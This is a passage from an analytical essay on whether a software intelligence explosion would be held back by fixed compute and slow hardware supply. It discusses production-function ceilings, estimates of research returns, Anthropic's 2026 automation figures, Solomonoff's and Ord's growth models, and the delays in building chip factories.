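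But whichever ingredient is newest will look like the missing one, and the hardware was often as new as the data. IBM made Deep Blue's chess chips for the 1997 match. Watson's processors went on sale the year before it won. Watson needed about two hours to answer a question on a single processor and a few seconds on its 90 servers, so it could not have played Jeopardy! on older hardware, even with the same documents.

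The ages also depend on which dates Wissner-Gross chose. He dated algorithms from an early predecessor but often dated datasets from their latest version. GoogLeNet's particular network design was new in 2014, and DeepMind first published its variant of the Atari algorithm in 2013. Using those dates lowers the average age of the algorithms from 18.2 years to 10.5. Watson's documents came largely from Wikipedia, which started in 2001. Counting from then raises the average age of the datasets from 2.7 years to 4.2. The datasets are still younger, but the algorithms are now two and a half times as old on average, rather than almost seven times.

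Some of the gap follows from how an achievement is defined. Nobody could have reached near-human performance on ImageNet before ImageNet existed, and people tend to build such a test when they think somebody might soon do well on it. The Atari "dataset" was a collection of decades-old games. The program produced its own data by playing for the equivalent of about 38 days, so in that case more compute meant more data.

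Looking only at six successes also leaves out the cases that could count against the idea. To show that data was the cause, Wissner-Gross would need to know how many good datasets appeared without a breakthrough, and how many breakthroughs came without a new dataset. In 2017, for example, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than Stockfish without any human games. It was given only the rules and played against itself on thousands of specialised processors.

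He suggested that, given the right text, existing algorithms and hardware might be enough for machines to write long compositions or pass standard exams within a few years. Language models can now do both, and better data is a large part of the reason, as Patel and Han's experiments suggest. But these models use the Transformer, which researchers introduced a year after his essay, and their training takes vastly more compute than anyone used in 2016.

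### Whether software ever comes late

In an online discussion of computing history, one commenter suggested sorting software by when it appeared relative to the hardware it needed. Some programs appeared when the necessary computing was unavailable or too expensive, and flourished later. Others appeared soon after it became cheap. A third group would be programs that nobody thought of until long after computers that could run them were cheap, but the commenter could think of no examples.

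Most of the ideas in this section came before affordable computers that could run them. These include Babbage's and Turing's programs, Gallager's codes, and Richardson's method, though the method also needed correction. Convolutional networks had to wait for better machines to handle photographs, but they could read postal codes on a workstation of the day. The 1950 weather forecasts did not have to wait, because Charney's group adapted their equations to the computer they had. The first spreadsheets and web browsers also appeared soon after suitable machines.

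Others in the discussion suggested candidates for the last group. One was peer-to-peer file sharing, which became popular around 2000, though computers had been able to transfer files since the 1970s. The delay probably had more to do with how few people were online and had files worth sharing. Another was binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. The method appeared in print in 1946 and the first published version without errors came in 1962, so what came late was a correction to an idea people already had.

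The better evidence comes from performance. Hippke's chess experiments suggest that programmers find improvements years after the hardware could have run them. But nobody in the discussion could name a whole new kind of program that suddenly became possible on machines that had been cheap for decades.

This record counts somewhat against the view that human-level AI will need one missing idea and very little hardware. It isn't strong evidence, because cases where the hardware was ready before the idea are hard to identify. People normally run a better method on the newest machine available, and few go back to check whether an older one would have been enough. A list of past cases also can't include any ideas that would work on today's computers but that nobody has had yet.

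### Why famous lags mislead

People remember Babbage because computers later succeeded. Lists of theories that came before the machines they needed rarely include the ones that failed once those machines were built, but someone deciding whether to trust a new AI design would need to know how many failed.

Long waits also make better stories than short ones, so any collection of famous lags must overstate the average wait. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of every 100 designs wait one year for a machine and the other 10 wait 30 years. The average wait is 3.9 years. If historians write about all the long waits but only a tenth of the short ones, the average wait in their books is more than 16 years.

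A list of only completed cases can err the other way, making lags look too short, because it leaves out designs that are still waiting for hardware and may turn out to have the longest lags of all. Nobody has built an Analytical Engine, for example, and no quantum computer is yet large enough to break ordinary encryption with Shor's 1994 algorithm.

The historical average is therefore a very poor guide to how long a design for human-level AI would wait for hardware. What people discovered once they had the machine is more useful evidence, and that depended on how well they could check the theory beforehand. Shannon's mathematics and the physics of uranium let them check a great deal. Richardson's equations were also good physics, but he still got a wildly wrong answer because he didn't know how errors in the data would behave. AI researchers currently have no theory as reliable as any of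 these for predicting what a new kind of training will produce.

### Designers far ahead of their builders

None of these cases closely resembles a superintelligence designing a successor, because in each one the designers thought at about the same speed as the builders and had limited knowledge of the builders' work. Babbage's may be the nearest. Swade calls him "the first inhabitant of a completely foreign country", because he couldn't make others understand what he had found. But Clement, a master toolmaker, knew far more than Babbage about making parts. The Manhattan Project's physicists designed the bombs and also worked alongside the engineers who built the plants.

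A much more capable designer might greatly shorten some of these lags but hardly affect others. Most of the 28 years between Richardson and ENIAC went into finding out why his method failed, developing better theory and learning to observe the upper air. Faster thinking could have helped with the first two. The Manhattan Project's engineers began building their main uranium plants in early 1943 and had enough uranium for one bomb in July 1945. A better designer might have chosen a more efficient process, but would still have had to build the plant and wait for it to separate the uranium.

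A good designer can also reduce the need for new hardware. Charney did this by replacing equations that ENIAC couldn't solve in time with ones it could. Babbage learned so much from designing the Analytical Engine that his second Difference Engine, which he never tried to build, needed a third as many parts as his first and had greater computing power.

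## Can more thinking make up for fixed hardware?

Enormous numbers of AI systems able to do research could look for savings like Charney's in AI itself while the stock of chips stayed the same.

Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of AI researchers on OpenAI's inference compute, which they think can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of words, a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by that figure gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading AI companies employ thousands, so the amount of thinking could grow a thousandfold or more. But the estimate counts all of OpenAI's inference compute, much of which presumably serves customers today.

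These researchers would also have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips too.

### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (a Lᵖ + (1 − a) Kᵖ)^(1/p)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is the amount of thinking and K is the compute for experiments. All three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much thinking matters relative to compute, and p describes how easily one can replace the other. Many economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − p), instead of p. When p is negative, σ is below 1.

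Now hold K at 1 and increase L. If p is −0.5, Lᵖ falls to 0.1 when thinking grows a hundredfold and to 0.001 when it grows a millionfold. As L grows without limit, the thinking term vanishes and leaves

ceiling = (1 − a)^(1/p)

With a = 0.5 and p = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5⁻⁵, or 32 times today's pace. The table shows the pace for different amounts of thinking, with a = 0.5 throughout.

| p | σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
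|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The top and bottom rows differ by less than a factor of two with ten times the thinking, but by a factor of 500 with a million times. So even careful measurements of what a few more researchers achieve would provide little evidence about the ceiling.

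The ceiling limits how fast progress can be, not how far it can go. At six times today's pace, progress that now takes a year would take two months. But if ideas get harder to find, the pace will fall again, and once research is near the ceiling, adding researchers can't restore it.

The ceiling also depends heavily on a. If companies divide their spending efficiently, a equals the share of research spending that pays for thinking. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With p = −0.2, the ceiling is about 8 if a is 1/3 and 243 if a is 2/3.

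### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon run out of compute. It took an elasticity of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which corresponds to p of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Tom Davidson responds in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. Economists' estimates of p range from −1.2 to −0.15, but he thinks the value for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

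Davidson doubts that estimates from other industries apply. They usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of many thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to put p closer to 0. The economist Charles Jones suggested that firms eventually invent ways of working that suit whichever input has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

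In the extreme case, AIs could do a neural network's arithmetic as part of their own thinking and need no separate experiments. Davidson, who credits this idea to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, agrees that it would be hopelessly impractical. AIs also need chips to think, so if hardware is fixed, a company can run more of them only by making them more efficient or by taking chips from something else, possibly the experiments.

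The formula includes the number of workers but not their ability. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. That speedup would exceed the ceiling for p = −0.4 without any extra compute. However, the sample is small, and the respondents were guessing about the importance of their own profession.

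Davidson also argues that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. A sceptic might reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that better algorithms don't increase the number of those. Davidson answers that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but it doesn't show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because companies had more researchers and more total compute every year.

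Another of his arguments starts from how high the ceiling could plausibly be. With unlimited brilliant researchers, a company could design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failures early and optimise every program it uses, so he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 "kinda implausible". His range for p comes largely from this judgement, so that range can't serve as independent evidence that the ceiling is high. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

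Davidson's last reason, and roughly his most important, is that some ways of improving AI may not need compute-heavy experiments. Researchers might learn enough from small experiments, build better software around existing models, or have models generate useful training data. When p is negative in the formula, a shortage of one input can hold back everything, but Davidson thinks only one of these routes has to work. He doesn't show that any of them would go far enough.

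He adds that within his range p makes little difference until thinking has grown about 100,000-fold. But it seems to matter sooner, since in the table a thousandfold increase gives a pace of 32 if p is 0 and only 10 if p is −0.2.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, despite limits on compute. He defines one as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. If algorithmic efficiency now triples each year, that increase equals 10.5 years of progress, too much to fit into a year if research can go no faster than six times today's pace. If efficiency rises 10x a year, Epoch AI's best guess, the increase equals five years of progress, which research at six times today's pace would complete in ten months if ideas got no harder to find. Uncertainty about the present rate can therefore matter as much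 as uncertainty about p.

### When each improvement makes the next one harder

Even without a ceiling, progress could slow down because researchers find the easiest improvements first. In Forethought's report on the software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Davidson use a toy model to explain how adding researchers can offset the growing difficulty of the problems. In the model, a single AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two AIs.

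If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, two AIs need three months to write the next 6 papers, four AIs need 4.5 months to write the 18 after that, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, so the model must break down at some point.

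An explosion therefore requires each doubling to take less than twice as much work as the last. Eth and Davidson express this as r > 1, where r is the number of times software doubles when the total research done doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. With r = 0.7, each takes 35% longer, so progress fizzles, but it could still be very fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold within the first year.

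Epoch AI estimates r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and at 0.8 for computer chess. Chan and colleagues report central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though in two of them the 90% range extends well below 1. Using averages from these areas, they calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation. The calculation leaves out any shortage of compute or data.

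These estimates come from years in which compute was also growing quickly. Researchers may have made progress partly because they had more chips each year, in which case r is too high for a world with fixed hardware. Suppose, for example, that p = 0, a = 0.5, and research compute grew at the same rate as the number of researchers. Because the estimates count only researchers, half of the effect attributed to them would actually come from compute. For thinking alone, the range of 1.2 to 1.9 would then become 0.6 to 0.95, and all three areas would fizzle, even though the formula has no ceiling when p is 0.

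Davidson thinks returns are comfortably high enough for an explosion if p is 0. They would not be on these assumptions, so his conclusion depends on how much past progress needed people and chips to grow together. Chan and colleagues also give reasons why estimates of r might be too low. Most estimates ignore improvements made after pre-training, and they treat a more capable AI as just a larger number of ordinary ones, even though a brilliant researcher may find things that no number of mediocre researchers would.

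### What AI companies' spending reveals

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of AI companies. They estimated staff numbers, wages, GPU rental prices and research compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for each of 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on price changes. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over the period. If companies can easily replace researchers with compute, they should respond by using far more compute per researcher, but if they need the two in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly change.

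Whitfill and Wu found σ = 2.58 when they used the raw amount of compute, which means compute and thinking are good substitutes and there is no ceiling on what more thinking can achieve with fixed hardware. They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, and found σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more experiments.

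An invented example shows how the same facts can give both answers. Suppose that wages stay the same, the price of compute halves, and a company quadruples both its research compute per researcher and the size of its largest training run. Compute use per researcher has doubled twice in response to one halving of the price, so σ is 2. But the company can run only as many full-size experiments per researcher as before, and each costs twice as much. If we count experiments instead of compute, the higher price hasn't changed the quantity used, so σ is 0.

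Which of these answers is right depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. If researchers can keep learning from small experiments, the raw amount of compute is the right measure. If the best methods show their value only at scale, the number of large experiments matters more. If researchers can always learn what they need from experiments at a fixed fraction of full size, say a thousandth, they can run a thousand times as many, but that number still doesn't grow when algorithms improve. For it to grow, they would have to learn from ever smaller fractions of a full-size run.

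The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant for every company in every year, which largely predetermines their estimate of zero. They warn that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. Epoch AI later estimated, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. The definitions may differ, but a ratio this uncertain for one company in one year is unlikely to have stayed constant across four companies for a decade.

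The more optimistic estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe their checks as giving similar results, but 0.89 is below 1 and so implies a ceiling, unlike 2.58. With a = 0.5, that ceiling would be roughly 325 times today's pace, high enough to fit Davidson's view.

### Work that extra researchers can't speed up

Sceptics have a more general argument that doesn't depend on experiments. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that bottlenecks could hold back a self-improving AI, because improving most parts of a process helps less and less if one essential part is hard to improve.

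Computer scientists know a version of this as Amdahl's law. If a step takes a fifth of the total time and nobody can speed it up, the whole job can't become more than five times faster. This case is the production function with p = −1 and a = 0.8. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at the AI company Anthropic, where human review of code became the constraint as the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more of it.

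Software itself can have such bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary processes, only one of which AI improves. If each uses half the compute, overall efficiency roughly doubles once the improved process needs almost none, and further work on it has almost no effect. They call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where researchers can easily check whether a change worked, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of network.

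If research is held up by tasks an AI can't do, more copies of that AI would not help, but a more capable AI might. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the two effects separately. In its model, efficiency lets the same chips supply more AI research, while capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do. The model leaves out limits on experimental and training compute, so it addresses a shortage of human skill but not of chips.

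METR ran a small test, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, of whether AI agents keep making progress when they can spend more. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, according to interviews with them. The agents found improvements more cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars. They seem to have run out of good ideas. A shortage of chips doesn't explain the plateau, because the spending covered experiments as well as thinking. This was one run on one task, however, and better agents might get further.

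Some steps also take time no matter how many researchers there are. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can last three months or more, which affects the generation time. Companies could avoid this delay by improving an existing model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same capability sooner.

### What AI research looked like in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing a large share of the work at the companies that build them, which gives a first chance to check these arguments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, so direct evidence has to come from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such evidence depends almost entirely on the patchy information companies release voluntarily.

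Anthropic's index of research automation is the most detailed of these releases. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area.

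All these figures are self-reported. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic derived them from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to judge AI-generated work is risky.

The index also measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26% that Claude led took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times faster. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. If each had been as useful as a human researcher, the company would already have had the huge increase in thinking assumed in these models.

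In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 5, was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. The model also did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's staff reported that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. But the company estimated that doubling overall progress this way would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed.

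*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disputes that estimate. Redwood guesses that overall progress would double if researchers' work went about five times faster, not forty. On that view, a real fourfold gain would already have had a large effect. Overall progress includes the growth of compute, which faster researchers don't directly affect. If compute growth accounts for half of overall progress, software progress has to triple for the total to double.

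Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI was improving research enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues developed. Their condition is

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seemed to be tripling each year. The 6.5 is based on capability rising by about 15 points when compute increases tenfold. So the condition holds if each extra point increases research effort by at least 15%.

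To estimate the actual gain per point, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the time of the earlier model and a fourfold gain with the later one, as Anthropic's staff reported, which works out to 9% a point. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. They think the staff's figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% a point, though those figures are also self-reported.

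Their conclusion that AI research was still below the threshold depends on the return to research. If algorithmic efficiency rises 10x a year instead of 3x, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would pass it. If efficiency rises only 1.5x a year, the threshold is about 42%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI says the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, but it hasn't published the share itself. The gain per point is probably increasing too, so a 16-point average may understate what the latest models contribute.

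Independent measures of capability don't clearly show AI research speeding itself up either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. This speedup came before AI agents did much research and around the time that models trained to reason at length arrived. Claude Mythos Preview later produced another apparent jump. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that the jump may have come from a larger model trained with more compute, in which case the faster pace might not last.

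## How quickly could a superintelligence obtain new hardware?

If AI research runs short of chips, a superintelligence has to get more or better ones. How long that takes depends on what it has to change. A factory can sometimes start making a new chip design at once, but a new kind of chipmaking machine can take decades to develop.

### The three feedback loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops through which AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using finished models. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print their circuits. The same number of factories then produces more computing power. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build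 and run additional factories and mine the materials for them.

| Loop | Main delays | Room to increase effective compute | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about 3 months | 10¹² times | 50% |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories, months; making the chips, many months | 10⁶ times | 65% |
| Chip production | Building factories, years | 10⁵ times | 80% |

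Forethought calls these numbers very rough. The probabilities leave out obstacles such as regulation and war, which is one reason the 50% is higher than Davidson's 10–40% for a software intelligence explosion. Another is that Davidson's estimate was for a much larger and faster increase.

The software figure is based on the assumption that the first AI as good as the best humans takes 10²⁹ operations to train, while a person uses about 10²⁴ to learn. Matching human learning would reduce the AI's training computation by a factor of 10⁵, and Forethought guesses that a further factor of 10⁷ might be possible, for a total of 10¹². If the first such AI needed only 10²⁷ operations, the total would fall to 10¹⁰.

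Forethought expects the present kind of chip technology to improve only about 100 times. The rest of the possible million-fold improvement would come from approaching Landauer's limit, which would need new kinds of chips. Most of the possible improvement therefore depends on the kind of work that takes longest. Chip production could grow about 10⁵ times using energy captured on Earth, and another 10⁹ times if people could use the sun's entire output.

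Forethought thinks the slower loops, hardware research and chip production, are more likely to accelerate. In the past, each doubling of the resources spent on hardware research led to roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. Those resources included equipment as well as thinking, so adding only AI researchers would achieve less, but Forethought still expects each doubling of thinking to produce more than one doubling of computing power per dollar. In chip production, twice as many robots could build twice as many new robots, and improvements in the robots would add to that growth, though scarce materials could slow it.

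AI progress could therefore slow and later speed up again. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a software explosion fades after a thousandfold improvement, and a lack of chips and factories then delays progress before it becomes extremely fast. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the hardware delays before progress has noticeably slowed.

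In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding doubts that such a loop would lead to an explosion. He quotes the engineer Ramez Naam, who pointed out that Intel already uses its computers to design faster chips, which then help it design the next ones. This loop has run for decades, and Intel's growth slowed. Chan and colleagues mention the same loop but think AI could differ because it might also replace the large teams of people Intel still needed.

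Vinding also replies that even with a million times as many agents writing software, hardware production and energy would soon become the bottlenecks. He adds that most machines and energy technologies already reach 15% to 40% of their maximum possible efficiency, so engineers can't double that efficiency more than a couple of times. Chips are an exception if Forethought is right about Landauer's limit, but a large increase in electricity would still have to come from building more power plants.

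### Solomonoff's infinity

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) worked out what happens when AIs do research that speeds up progress in the hardware they run on. The price of computing was halving about every four years at the time. He assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community, and then added AIs to that community.

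Let c be the size of the community, including AIs, x the amount of computing a dollar buys, and R the yearly spending on AIs. Both c and x start at 1. Solomonoff's equations are

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here A is ln(2)/4, which gives one halving of the price every four years when c is 1. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The community's growth depends on the square of its size, c, so c reaches infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff calculates that this takes 4.62 years if R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys AIs equal to the whole human community. It takes 11.11 years at a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years at a hundredth. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth comes from better computers.

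Solomonoff didn't believe the prediction of infinite growth. He wrote that such results usually show that the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that the price of computing would keep falling, since it had done so only because engineers kept introducing new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He still thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

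His equations also leave out manufacturing. In them, AIs start work the day someone buys them, and a better chip goes on sale as soon as someone thinks of it.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord uses the simpler version, in which the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, for a total of 4 years.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than six months. The first three still take 3.5 years in total. The fourth takes six months instead of three, so after 4 years there have been only four doublings, and the computers are 16 times faster. From then on, their speed doubles twice a year.

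| Shortest possible doubling | Speed after 4 years | Time to become about a million times faster |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | Just under 4 years |
| 1 month | 64x | 5.1 years |
| 6 months | 16x | 12 years |
| 1 year | 8x | 21 years |
| 2 years | 4x | 40 years |

Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve by a factor of a million. Even with a six-month minimum, computers would reach that limit in 12 years, which is very fast by the chip industry's standards. With a two-year minimum, the AIs' extra speed would make no difference.

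### Why the generation time has to approach zero

Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, however short. If each round takes at least a second, for example, only a finite number of rounds fit into a year. Each round makes a finite improvement, so the total after a year is finite, however large the improvements are.

Infinite growth therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Suppose that the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on. They become arbitrarily short, but their total length has no limit. It takes more than 12,000 rounds to fill ten years, and any longer period also contains a finite number. If the rounds instead take 1 year, 1/4 of a year, 1/9 of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into about 1.64 years. Moravec had noticed the same difference in his own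 model of self-improving computers.

Whether improvement reaches infinity in a finite time depends on how quickly the rounds get shorter, and surprisingly little on the size of each improvement. Adding the same small amount each round is enough if the rounds shorten fast enough, but if they don't, even enormous multiplications are not. Ord therefore warns against looking only at doubling times, which can fall towards zero because each round achieves more, even though every round still takes three months.

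Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, prove a similar result for the equations behind the estimates of r, the return to research. They add a fixed delay between inventing an improvement and using it for further research. During any period as long as the delay, the AI doing the research uses only improvements invented before the period began, so its ability and the progress it can make are both finite.

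For one set of values, software quality in the model reaches infinity after about 16.7 months if there is no delay. With a three-month delay it stays finite, but its logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software would go from 10 times its starting quality to 100 times in 6.4 months, 10,000 times in about 13 months and 100 million times in about 19 months. Keeping up with this growth would be almost as hard as keeping up with growth that reaches infinity.

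Li and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't cover a system with another feedback channel that works instantly. Real AI systems have feedback channels that are faster than training, but Ord's argument still applies to these channels if each one takes some minimum time.

He thinks such a minimum is very likely. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds, while improving the main training process takes months. In his slowest example, designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), the method that prints the finest patterns on current chips, could take decades.

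Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements if nothing else changes. If he is right, an AI couldn't keep improving by using only the loop that takes seconds and ignoring the one that takes decades. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold may get somewhat better, but the model inside it stays the same. Ord's expectation is a judgement about AI and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

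If he is right, progress would speed up while machines took over from human researchers, then settle at a steady rate once the generation time could fall no further. If each round multiplied capability by the same factor, capability would grow exponentially until it approached some upper limit. That could still be dangerously fast. If AI made research ten times faster and did nothing else, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the earlier rate.

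### How long new hardware takes now

Recent projects give an idea of the present delays:

| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Train a leading model | Current training runs | 3 months or more |
| Fill an existing building with AI chips | xAI's Colossus in Memphis, 2024 | 122 days, according to the company |
| Build a factory for advanced processors | TSMC's first Arizona factory | 2021 to late 2024 |
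| Build a memory factory | Micron's new factory in Idaho | 2023 to 2027, as the company expected in 2025 |
| Connect a power plant to the US grid | Typical plant completed in 2023 | Nearly 5 years from application to operation |

These are mostly single projects, and projects elsewhere can be faster or slower. The memory factory matters because extra AI processors are of little use without large amounts of fast memory, which usually comes from different companies.

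Some of this work can overlap, so adding all these times together would exaggerate the wait. For example, a company can build a data centre while TSMC builds a factory. But the factory has to exist before it can make chips, and the chips have to exist before anyone can train a model on them. If building the factory takes 3.5 years, making the chips takes six months, installing them takes four months and training takes three months, the new model arrives after about 4.6 years, even with its design ready on the first day.

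A superintelligence that also needed a new kind of lithography would have to wait for someone to build and test the machines before factories could use them. Researchers started work on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in the 1980s, and chipmakers first used it for mass production around 2019.

### Which delays it could shorten

Money and organisation explain some of these times. xAI built Colossus in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines, because the local grid couldn't supply enough power at first. A superintelligence with enough money could presumably do the same. But xAI could buy chips that Nvidia had already designed and TSMC had already made, so it didn't have to produce the hardware, which is much harder than installing it.

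TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled workers for delays at its Arizona factory. In Kumamoto, Japan, a company it controls started building in April 2022 and was producing chips by the end of 2024, almost a year faster than in Arizona. The Kumamoto chips are older and simpler, which may explain some of the difference. Still, robots or better instructions for ordinary builders might save much of the construction time, and governments could choose to issue permits faster.

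The months a chip spends in the factory are harder to remove. Building it takes hundreds of steps on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Many of these steps have to happen in order, and heating a wafer or depositing a layer on it takes a certain time. But wafers also spend much of their time queuing, because manufacturers keep their expensive machines as busy as possible. A superintelligence could finish a small batch sooner by letting it skip the queue. Shortening the wait for every batch would require more machines, or leave the existing ones idle more often and reduce total output.

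Chan and colleagues accept that even AI far beyond human ability might not speed up technology much, because it would still have to run experiments, create supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulations. Regulations can change quickly if people agree, but experiments and supply chains are partly physical. A better designer would need fewer experiments but might still need some, as the designers of the plutonium bomb did.

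Forethought uses biology to estimate the shortest time in which a self-copying industry could double its computing power. Fruit flies can double their numbers, and so their total number of brains, in days. The industry might therefore double its computing power about as quickly, although a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs.

This comparison is about an industry that doesn't exist yet, so a superintelligence would have to get its first new hardware from today's factories, machines and suppliers. Forethought argues that slow steps needn't hold everything back, because AI will automate the fast steps first and use the resulting progress to shorten the slow ones. That works only if the fast steps can improve enough. On Forethought's figures, software might well improve enough, but the present kind of chip technology can improve only a hundredfold before the slow steps become necessary.

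### Getting more from existing factories and chips

A superintelligence could avoid the longest delays by designing better chips for existing factories. Forethought says these factories can often start printing a new design immediately, whereas an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until the new machines are built and installed.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) explains why faster design may save less time than it appears. An AI can write the code for a circuit in minutes, but engineers then have to verify that the circuit does what they intended, that signals arrive on time and that the change hasn't broken another part of the chip. Changing a single line of code can affect large areas of the physical layout.

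Software companies advertise large gains in parts of this process. Synopsys, for example, reported that AI made one design and checking task up to 50 times faster. By Amdahl's law, if that task took half of a project's time, the whole project would be only about twice as fast.

Mistakes can also force a chip to be manufactured again. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects succeeded with the first version they manufactured, and 75% finished late. If making and testing each version takes six months, a chip that needs one correction takes a year, even if the AI designs it instantly. The survey covered human teams, and a company that sells design tools sponsored it. A superintelligence might simulate its designs well enough to get most of them right the first time, which would make this objection much weaker.

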